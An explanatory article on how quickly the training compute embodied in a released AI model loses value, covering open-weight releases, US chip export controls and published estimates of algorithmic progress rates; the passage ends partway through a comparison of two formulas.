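# How fast the compute embodied in a released AI model loses its value

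## What does it mean for a trained model's compute to lose value?

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, and anyone who obtains the finished model does not have to repeat it. The amount of computation this saves shrinks over time, because better methods and data let later developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. A machine loses value in a similar way when manufacturers keep learning to build it more cheaply. How fast the value falls matters most when a developer gives a model away to the public, and for recipients who could not have afforded the original training run.

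### Training compute, weights and open release

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train a model. It depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are, how much of their capacity the developer uses and how long training lasts. Training compute is a convenient measure for policy because a developer can estimate it before training begins and it is proportionate to the cost of the computing, two properties listed in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a cost of about $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4, the first training run to pass 10^25 FLOP.

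Training compute produces a set of weights, which are the model's numerical parameters. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US Department of Commerce export rule, describes the process. A developer first designs an architecture, an arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and writes it in code. At this stage the outputs are meaningless. Training then feeds large quantities of data through the model while an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Architectures are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, but producing the weights of an advanced model requires running thousands of advanced chips for several months or more, so the compute is embodied in the weights.

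An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, described the consequences in a 2024 report. Users can customise the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (a short further round of training on new data), with much less computing power than training a new model would take. They can also run it on their own hardware, where the developer can't see how they use it. The developer cannot take the model back, because people who have copies can share them by other routes. Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

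Someone who receives a model's weights still needs compute to run the model, and NTIA pointed out that the overall saving depends on how much the user needs to run it.

### Developers short of compute

Many developers cannot train models at the leaders' scale. Money is the obstacle for universities and start-ups, and Chinese companies also face US export controls. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them. It extended the rules to more countries in 2023, and in December 2024 it added certain high-bandwidth memory, a key component of such chips. Scharre (2024) noted in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, that officials meant to hold the technical threshold constant while chips improved. If the controls worked, the hardware gap would widen with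 each new generation of chips.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American in 2026 that the controls had constrained the compute of Chinese labs and that "they talk about it all the time." A developer in this position is a compute-constrained rival, meaning that a lack of money or chips keeps its largest possible training run much smaller than the leader's.

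Open weights have been one way around the shortage. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many Chinese labs at first built on Meta's open models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. By 2026 Chinese companies were publishing strong models of their own. Moonshot uploaded the full weights of its Kimi K3 on July 27. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* links Beijing's support for such releases to a wish to hedge against American bans on computing exports.

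### Three quantities and one formula

Embodied compute is the compute used to train a model. Anyone who has the model's weights can use it without repeating that training. Researchers at RAND similarly describe weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and compute. Saying that embodied compute "loses value" can conflate three different quantities.

A trained model's compute loses value as its replacement compute falls. Replacement compute is the training compute that someone would need today to produce an equally capable model. It can fall even though the compute originally spent, say 10^26 FLOP, is fixed. Accountants similarly separate a machine's historical cost from its replacement cost. A model's usefulness can change separately from its replacement compute. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and still reads digits as well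 as it did then, although reproducing it now takes almost no compute. A chatbot may lose most of its users in the week that a better one appears, while its replacement compute has hardly changed.

If replacement compute falls at a steady rate, a short formula describes it:

V(t) = C × r^(−t)

Here C is the compute embodied in the model at release, t is the number of years since release, and V(t) is the replacement compute at time t. The annual reduction factor r is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year, so r = 10 means that the same capability needs a tenth as much compute after one year. The halving time, found by setting r^(−t) equal to one half, is 12 × ln 2 / ln r months.

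Take a model with 10^26 FLOP of embodied compute and r = 10. The ratio ln 2 / ln 10 is about 0.30, so replacement compute has halved after 3.6 months. After a year it is 10^25 FLOP. A factor of 10 is also the best guess in an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, though the essay's author puts an 80% credible interval of 2 to 50 around it. The consequences of that range for the same model are far apart:

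| r | Halving time | Replacement compute after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 50 | 2.1 months | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^22 FLOP |

The formula is simplified in that it treats r as constant over time and the same for all sizes of training run and kinds of capability. It also sets V(0) = C, which is correct only if the developer trained the model as efficiently as anyone could at the time. Replacement compute starts below C if the original run was wasteful, and above C for a rival with worse methods than the original developer.

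"Equal capability" also needs a measure. Pilz and colleagues use "performance" for a model's score on a metric, such as its error on test data, and "capabilities" for the real-world problems it can solve. They write that performance rises smoothly with compute, while capabilities may emerge abruptly. A rival could therefore come close to a released model on the metric and still lack the ability that made the released model valuable.

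### The access effect and the performance effect

The same improvements that make an old model cheap to reproduce also let the leaders build better ones. Pilz and colleagues put both in one model, which they adapted from earlier work on data efficiency. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware price performance, written f_h, converts the money into a compute budget of b operations, so b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the budget into performance, p = f_a(b), provided there is enough training data. Putting one inside the other gives

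p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve with time, which shifts the curve of performance against investment to the left and upwards. The leftward shift is the access effect, in which a given level of performance comes to cost less, so more developers can afford it. The upward shift is the performance effect, in which a given budget achieves higher performance than before.

Progress from better algorithms, leaving out cheaper chips, can be measured in two ways. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the rise in the best capability attainable with a given amount of compute. The depreciation formula describes catch-up progress and does not measure how far ahead the leading model has moved in the meantime.

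An example with three developers shows how the effects combine. At first, nobody can train a model with some Capability X. As efficiency improves, a large investor can train one, then a company with a moderate budget, and later an individual. By then the two richer developers have moved well past X. Capabilities spread, but the large investor keeps its lead, at least as long as extra performance is still worth something.

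Pilz and colleagues built the example on three assumptions that they then relaxed. One was that investment stays constant, but AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest companies, which widened the gap. Another was that every developer benefits equally from efficiency gains. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023, so part of the progress now stays inside the leading companies.

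The remaining assumption, that developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves, fails when a developer releases a model's weights. If the large investor publishes its weights, the individual gets Capability X immediately and skips the whole wait, while the company with the moderate budget skips a shorter one. The head start is how much sooner a release gives a rival a capability than the rival's best alternative would. A release gives the largest head start to whoever has the least compute.

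### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

A trained model's compute loses value faster in dollars than in FLOP, because chips also get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues give the example of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. This cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a roughly 200-fold fall.

Two other figures in their paper allow a rough division of that fall. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which gives a factor of 4 over the period. The compute needed for 93% accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, which gives a factor of about 40. Their product is 160, close to the observed 200 given how round the numbers are. By this estimate, better algorithms account for most of the fall, with an r of about 2.5. These figures are for image classifiers of the last decade,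 so they are not a sound basis for estimating the rate for a language model of 2026.

The division matters because export controls act only on f_h. A rival that cannot buy new chips loses the benefit of f_h but keeps that of f_a, as long as the improved methods reach it. Scharre estimated that by 2027 a developer confined to older, export-compliant chips could pay about ten times as much for the same training run, if the controls were as effective as possible. He also estimated that the cost of training to any fixed level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, mostly because of better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the fast end of his range, it improves about 180-fold in five years, compared with a gain of about fivefold from chips. Because export controls act only on hardware, algorithmic progress, as the term applies to r, includes better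 methods and better training data but excludes cheaper hardware.

### The argument that a release adds little

If replacement compute falls fast enough, one might conclude that publishing a model's weights hardly changes what a compute-constrained rival can do. Set out in full, the reasoning has four premises:

1. The compute needed to replace a released model falls fast.
2. The rival can use the improvements that make it fall.
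3. What remains of the replacement compute is soon within the rival's budget.
4. A head start of months is worth little.

A release would then add little to what the rival was about to have anyway. No single author appears to make the whole argument. Its parts come from works written for other purposes, and most hold only under certain conditions.

Scharre comes closest to supporting the claim that replacement compute comes within reach, but on a scale of years, and the argument needs months. He expected chip controls to delay the spread of any given capability by "only a few additional years", because algorithmic progress alone cuts the cost so quickly. Developers without access to better hardware could match leading models two to three years later. The Epoch AI essay goes further, saying that if innovations are easy to replicate, novices will have the compute to train models that can help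 them develop bioweapons shortly after leading models become good enough to do so. The essay presents this as an implication that holds only if the numbers support it.

For both writers, the conclusion depends on improvements spreading freely, and there is reason to doubt that they do. According to Pilz and colleagues, advances that companies no longer publish spread through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged in January 2025 that closed models were ahead of open ones partly because their developers had proprietary methods that got more capability from the same resources. Where rivals lack such methods, the r they can use is smaller than the r of the leading companies.

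The claim that a few months hardly matter most closely resembles the test of marginal risk that NTIA adopted for open weights. That test considers only the risk a release adds to what closed models, other technologies and already public weights pose. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned in the same way when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have an incentive to divert them. Both comparisons are with what already exists, whereas the four-premise argument compares a release with what will exist before long. A rival that will have a capability next year still lacks it today. Even when the comparison is with existing systems, NTIA cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

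### The opposing view

On the day a model is released, its compute has not yet lost any value, so V(0) equals C and the recipient gets the whole training run at once. This matters because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, actors who lack the weights of an advanced model cannot train their own unless they have thousands of advanced chips. Scharre wrote that Chinese labs have no need to train large models if they can download them, and he described the availability of state-of-the-art open models as "negating the effectiveness of chip export controls." His estimate of a lag of two to three years is consistent with this, because a lab that downloads a model today saves the full training run even if it could afford to train an equal model some years later.

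A release is also irreversible. Pilz and colleagues recommend that developers give weights only to responsible researchers, because publication spreads a model's capabilities immediately and for good. Copies cost almost nothing to make, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a terrorist organisation that obtained the weights could keep the model's full capabilities permanently. So a developer who releases a model believing that r is 10, and later learns that it was 2, cannot correct the mistake.

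Even when a training run fits within a rival's budget, it uses chips the rival may need for other work. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* mentions that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve their users while also training their next models. A start-up that downloads a model equal to the one it would have trained can use its chips for one of those purposes instead. So even late in the depreciation, the weights save it V(t) of scarce compute.

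The sharpest disagreement is over how much a delay of months matters. Pilz and colleagues argue that society can use the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors to prepare, and they advise developers against shortening it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also considered such delays important. It set the chip allowances for approved data-centre companies in many countries so that their clusters would stay about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models. At r = 10, the replacement compute of a 10^26 FLOP model drops to 10^25 FLOP in that time.

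But the rule left open-weight models out of its controls. The Department of Commerce knew of none trained on more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that for the time being their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks. Within four months, after a change of administration, the department announced it would rescind the whole rule.

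## How fast does the compute needed for a fixed capability fall?

Recent estimates of the annual reduction factor r for language models range from about 2.5 to about 60, so replacement compute may halve every two to nine months. Epoch AI's best guess for r is 10. Most of the low figures come from studies of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The high figures come from models released between 2023 and 2025 and include some of the gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers turn the raw model into an assistant or teach it to reason before it answers.

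To estimate r, researchers collect the release date, training compute and a measure of capability for a set of models. Some then fit an equation that divides each gain in capability between extra compute and better algorithms. Others choose a capability level and plot the smallest training run that had reached it by each date. The slope of that line gives the rate of decline.

### Measurements on models up to 2023

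The earliest measurements concerned image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt popular open-source image classifiers and compared how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. They found that the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Over the seven or eight years between AlexNet and the 2020 study, that is an r of 1.6 to 1.7, or a halving time of 15 to 18 months.

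Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted an equation to existing results for image classifiers instead of training new models. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, an r of 2.5. They attributed 25 to 70% of the improvement in performance to algorithms and 30 to 55% to extra compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same approach to language. They used 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, with scores on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two long-established collections of text. The score is the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

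L = A / N^α + B / D^β

A, B, α and β are constants. The original law also has a constant for the error that no model can remove, but they generally left it out because they could not estimate it well from their data and including it did not change the result. To represent progress, they multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication. A model from 2022 then counts as equal to a larger model trained on more data with 2012 methods.

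Training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In terms of doubling times,

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If better methods doubled effective parameters every two years and effective data every year, for example, effective compute would double every eight months. Equivalently, the compute needed for a fixed performance would halve every eight months.

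The fitted halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This gives an r of 2.7, with an interval of roughly 1.8 to 5. Later writers usually round the central figure to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, 2 to 6, which it credits to a 2024 study. According to Epoch AI, re-running the analysis on updated data leaves the central estimate at 3 but widens the interval, which then runs from 1.5 to 64.

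Even an r of 2.7 is high for software. In other fields, including linear programming and game playing, algorithmic improvements have often had the same effect as doubling compute every one to two years, an r of 1.4 to 2. Ho and colleagues' figure for language models also excludes post-training, meaning the fine-tuning methods and prompting techniques that make a trained model more useful. These have become much more important since 2023.

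### How 38 benchmarks become one capability number

Text-prediction loss is a narrow measure of what a modern chatbot can do. Benchmarks that test more useful skills rarely cover more than a year or two of progress each, because they are too hard for earlier models and soon become too easy for later ones. OpenAI's GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so the test cannot distinguish them. Older tests cannot distinguish recent models either, because those models get nearly everything right.

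Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, joined many benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that each model m has a capability C_m and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is small for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks.

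The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and they dropped any model with three scores or fewer. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match all the scores as closely as possible. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as scores from other models link their benchmarks.

Only differences on the scale have meaning, so the researchers had to fix a zero point and a unit. They gave WinoGrande, a test of whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The formula predicts a WinoGrande score of 83% for OpenAI's original GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, and 93% for GPT-5 at its high setting, which has a capability of 2.65. The gap between the two models' predicted scores would be much larger on a harder benchmark.

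The best available models gained about 0.55 units a year, nearly the distance between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise over time is not built into the scale.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to continuously updated data and rescales the results into larger numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

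### From capability to compute

Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute F with the equation

C = k log F + b

The logarithm is natural. Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute when methods stay the same, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. A model with a higher b reaches a given capability with less compute. Calculating r takes three steps.

1. Estimate k from families of models that differ in compute but share algorithms and data. Enough data existed for Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each family. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.
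2. Use this k to calculate b for every model, by subtracting k log F from its capability. Among models that set a new capability record when they appeared, b rose by 0.297 a year. This step left out distilled models, meaning those trained on the outputs of another model.
3. Convert the annual rise in b into compute. For C to stay the same while b rises by 0.297, k log F has to fall by 0.297. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

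An r of 6 corresponds to a halving time of 4.6 months. In the fit, algorithms contribute about 0.30 of the 0.55 units gained at the frontier each year, and extra compute contributes about 0.25. With k at 0.168, a gain of 0.25 units requires about 4.5 times as much compute each year, close to the fivefold annual growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest models. Without algorithmic progress, going from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's would take about 500 times as much compute.

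The estimate is very sensitive to k, as the results for the individual Llama families show. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Family used for k | k | Annual rise in b | r, from capability records | r, from best algorithmic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2–10) | 8 (6–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1–10) | 4 (3–6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7–50) | 30 (20–40) |

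A lower k raises r in two ways. If compute adds less capability, better algorithms must explain more of the observed progress, so b rises faster. Dividing by a smaller k also turns each unit of b into a larger saving in compute. Both changes act inside an exponential, so lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 multiplies r by about five. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result and could not explain it, but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range for r is 1 to 50.

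The last column of the table follows the models with the highest b at each date, whatever their capability. Models that set capability records may have a lower b, because a developer can set a record by spending a great deal of compute on ordinary methods. Following the highest-b models raises the central estimate of r from 6 to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. This estimate is closer to replacement compute, which depends on the best methods available for matching an older model, not on the current record holder's methods.

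Other ways of estimating k gave other answers from much the same data:

- Fitting one line through all models with known compute gave a k of 0.22 and an r of 2.7 for capability records, or 3.5 for the best algorithmic quality. This method probably makes r too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the line credits compute with some of the gain from algorithms.
- A regression that estimated the effects of compute and release date together gave an r of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 40. It has trouble separating the two effects because compute and algorithms improved at the same time.
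- Keeping distilled models in the data added Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as a fourth family and gave an r of about 5.

### The least compute at each capability level

The direct method does not use k. Ho and colleagues tried it in an appendix as a check on their main result. They divided the capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they found the first model and then each later model that used less compute than any before it. They fitted a line in the ten bands that had at least three such models. The annual reduction factors ranged from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, and the researchers considered them less reliable than the estimate from k.

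Aaron Scher used this as his main method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which was then an equally weighted average of ten widely used benchmarks. The index is easier to understand than the ECI because a score is still roughly the percentage of tasks done correctly. But it doesn't adjust for difficulty, so ten points on an easy benchmark count as much as ten points on a hard one. For reasoning models, Scher used the score at the highest effort setting.

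His procedure was as follows:

1. Set capability levels at 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 65 points.
2. For each level, list the models that reached or exceeded it, in order of release.
3. Keep only the models that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against time. The slope gives r for that level.
5. Combine the slopes for all levels into one figure.

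Twelve levels had at least two models, the minimum needed for a line. The 20-point level is one of the better supported, with eight models released between March 2023 and July 2025, and it gave a factor r of 8.6. The factor was 17 at 30 points, 26 at 35 and 17 at 40, but 210 at 25 points and about 30,000 at 45.

The average of these results depends a good deal on how it is calculated. Scher averaged the logarithms of the factors, which limits the influence of extreme values. He weighted each level by his own judgement of how informative it was, and gave no weight to levels of 50 points and above. The weighted mean was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 57, which he rounded to 60. The median across the levels was 16. Much of the gap comes from the 45-point level, without which the weighted mean would be about 25. Restricting the data to models with the most certain compute figures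 gave a weighted mean of 47 and a median of 13.

After also considering the earlier literature, Scher expected r to be about 20, rather than 60, in the following year, with an 80% confidence interval of 2 to 200. At an r of 20, replacement compute halves every 2.8 months.

### Two Qwen models

Scher checked the trend against two models from Alibaba. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher added 10% for post-training to reach 8.6 × 10^24.

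Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months later. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so training it takes much less compute. Scher put its training compute at 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, one eleventh of the older model's. In its reasoning mode, the newer model still outperformed the older one.

An elevenfold reduction in seven and a half months corresponds to an r of about 47. At the weighted mean of 57, the same reduction would take 7.1 months, so the pair fits Scher's trend. At an r of 10 it would take a year, and at an r of 3 more than two years.

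The new model also reasons at length before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis benchmarks, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, so it replaced some training compute with extra compute at the time of use. Reasoning does not explain the whole gain, because the base versions of the two models, before post-training, were also very close in capability. Scher chose two models that were both near the lowest compute for their capability, so the pair cannot establish a general rate. It does show that one developer achieved a tenfold reduction in well under a year.

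### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Both methods can mislead readers who assume that every estimate of "algorithmic progress" measures the same quantity. Researchers can measure catch-up progress on existing models. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with models that nobody built, such as one that uses 2012 methods and 2025 compute. Researchers usually approximate this comparison by training a series of small models with the old methods and extrapolating to larger sizes.

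In the equation C = k log F + b, frontier progress determines catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the gain in capability at fixed compute, which is the annual rise of 0.30 in b. Dividing that rise by k gives catch-up progress, the sixfold fall in compute at fixed capability. Ho and colleagues also measured the gain at fixed compute directly, by comparing models with similar training budgets. Across 19 budget levels it ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4.

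The two rates can differ in practice, most clearly with distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT with about 3% of its training compute, but it was not better than BERT. Epoch AI points out that if the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets later developers match its result with less compute but does not let them exceed it with another 10^25 FLOP.

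Followers also benefit from knowing that a capability is possible, which the first developer had to find out, and they may have learned part of the method. A leader has no one to copy, and if extra compute brings diminishing returns at the frontier, it may need a great deal of compute for each further gain.

Replacement compute falls with catch-up progress, because a rival matching a released model needs to reach a level that already exists. The leader's later progress doesn't change how much compute the rival needs.

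The speed of the frontier can also change, though such a change does not directly measure catch-up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal research in the autumn of 2026 and found that the capability of the company's models, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's researchers as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Better methods at Anthropic would raise r for rivals only if the rivals obtained those methods or substitutes for them.

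Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because the compute counted for a distilled model excludes the compute used to train its larger teacher model. Scher argued for including them, since followers will use existing models to train new ones. For replacement compute, Scher's choice is better if the rival has access to a suitable teacher. A rival without one faces a lower r. If the only suitable teacher is the released model itself, part of the fall in replacement compute would not have happened without the release.

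### Best guesses and newer estimates

Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the estimates in February 2026 for the Epoch AI essay, which gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction per year. That figure covers all training compute and is a judgement rather than a calculated result. Several methods agreed that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, which Ho thought was unlikely to be a coincidence, but he thought the data were too poor to support any exact figure.

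The main estimates only partly capture gains from post-training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), for example, obtained an r of 3 (95% confidence interval 2 to 40), mostly from pre-training. In Epoch AI's list of post-training estimates, a single technique usually gave the same gain as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. The first reasoning models brought a gain of roughly tenfold on mathematics and graduate-level science questions. These are one-off gains from particular methods, so converting them into an annual rate requires knowing how often such methods appear. Anthropic's safety policy included an informal figure of 3 a year for post-training, without explanation.

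Two comparisons in Ho's review point to lower values. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho used the scores of older GPT models to calculate an r of 2 to 5 for the years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small networks with older and newer designs, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, and found an improvement of 2.23 times a year at that scale. Their experiments did not include post-training, and they took the contribution of better data from earlier literature.

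Other figures from the period are also near 3 or 4 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay of February 2026, lists an eight-month halving time from Epoch AI, a guess of about 4 a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the prices of open models. Their similarity is weak support for any of them, because Epoch's figure concerns pre-training and Gundlach's concerns the cost of running a model.

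The most recent pooled figure is also indirect evidence about r, because it concerns the compute needed to run AI systems, which can fall faster than the compute needed to train them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated how quickly this compute falls because the rate affects how much research AI systems could do with a fixed supply of chips. He combined four estimates, giving the most weight to the price study by Gundlach and colleagues. In that study, the cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. The other three estimates, which concern training, brought the pooled figure down to 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli noted that the sources disagree by an order of magnitude.

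Policy writers have not settled on one value either. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might keep the ability to restrain AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 a year. For language models of the mid-2020s, the direct measurements suggest that an r below 3 is too low for catch-up progress when post-training is included. Values well above 20 depend heavily on a few capability levels and on how one averages them. A value around 10 fits both the Rosetta Stone estimates for the best algorithmic quality and the median of its direct check, but these share much of their data with each other and with Scher's analysis.

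The table lists the main estimates. Some of the ranges in brackets are statistical confidence intervals, some are personal judgements, and others are the spread between calculations. The halving times correspond to the central values.

| Estimate | Models from | What it covers | r | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 2012 to about 2019 | Image classifiers | 1.6–1.7 | 15–18 months |
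| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | 2012–2022 | Image classifiers | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Language models, pre-training only | 2.7 (1.8–5) | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, capability records | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training, no distilled models | 6 (1–50) | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, best algorithmic quality | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training, no distilled models | 9 (3–40) | 3.8 months |
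| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct check | 2023–2025 | Least compute in each capability band | 10 (2–400) | 3.6 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Not a single stated period | Mostly pre-training | 3 (2–40) | 7.6 months |
| MIRI, 2025, median | 2023–2025 | Least compute at each level, with distilled and reasoning models | 16 | 3.0 months |
| MIRI, 2025, weighted mean | 2023–2025 | Least compute at each level, with distilled and reasoning models | 60 | 2.0 months |
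| MIRI, 2025, overall view | Forecast for 2026 | Catch-up progress | 20 (2–200) | 2.8 months |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Judgement from earlier studies | All training compute, with post-training | 10 (2–50) | 3.6 months |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Pooled from earlier studies | Mainly the compute needed to run a model | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) | 9 months |

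## How far can these estimates be trusted?

The published estimates are good evidence that replacement compute falls severalfold each year, but poor evidence for any exact rate. Most objections suggest that the figures are too high, though some errors could make them too low. Some objections concern the equation that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to models from 2012 to 2023, while others concern the trend lines that Scher drew through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used the least compute.

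### Gains that grow with the size of a training run

The 2024 study implies that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient in roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations responsible. They ran ablations on a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, swapping individual components for older ones and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) made training about 1.9 times as efficient, and so did moving the layers that keep the network's internal values in range. A newer schedule for the size of the training steps improved efficiency by less than 5%.

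Multiplying the separate gains also overestimated the combined gain. The effects of four changes multiplied to a factor of 3.4, but reversing all four at once made the model only 1.3 times less efficient. The full change from an LSTM, an older design, to the modern transformer that replaced it in today's language models gave a factor of 6.3. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other studies for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and designs that use only part of the network at a time. This brought the combined factor to about 60, which left a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

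When they trained larger models, the gap between the two designs widened, though only an extrapolation to far larger runs accounts for most of the missing factor. With training runs of about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the same loss. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times as much. A gap widens in this way when two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a × F^(−p) for the old design and b × F^(−q) for the new one, where F is training compute and q is larger than p. If the old design needs F operations to reach some loss, the new one needs F / g(F), where

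g(F) = (a/b)^(1/q) × F^(1 − p/q)

The gain g rises with F. The usual estimates assume that p and q are equal, which would make g the same at every scale.

One other innovation, the Chinchilla correction, became more valuable with scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had recommended too little training data for large models, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the balance in a study known as Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the gains from this correction and from the switch to transformers to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the largest training runs of 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 725, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7 and the remaining innovations for 2.6. Together they make training about 6,900 times as efficient, which corresponds to an r of 2.23.

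A developer with small training runs gains less from these methods than a leader. The two LSTM measurements imply that the transformer's advantage grows about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would get roughly 40% of the leader's gain. For runs of 10^18 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 20-fold algorithmic progress over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain they assume for hardware. The 20-fold estimate is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold gap in their own smaller experiments.

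In an extreme case, a small developer could never catch up by waiting. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two simple models, in which T is training compute, A is the quality of algorithms and C is capability:

C = A × T

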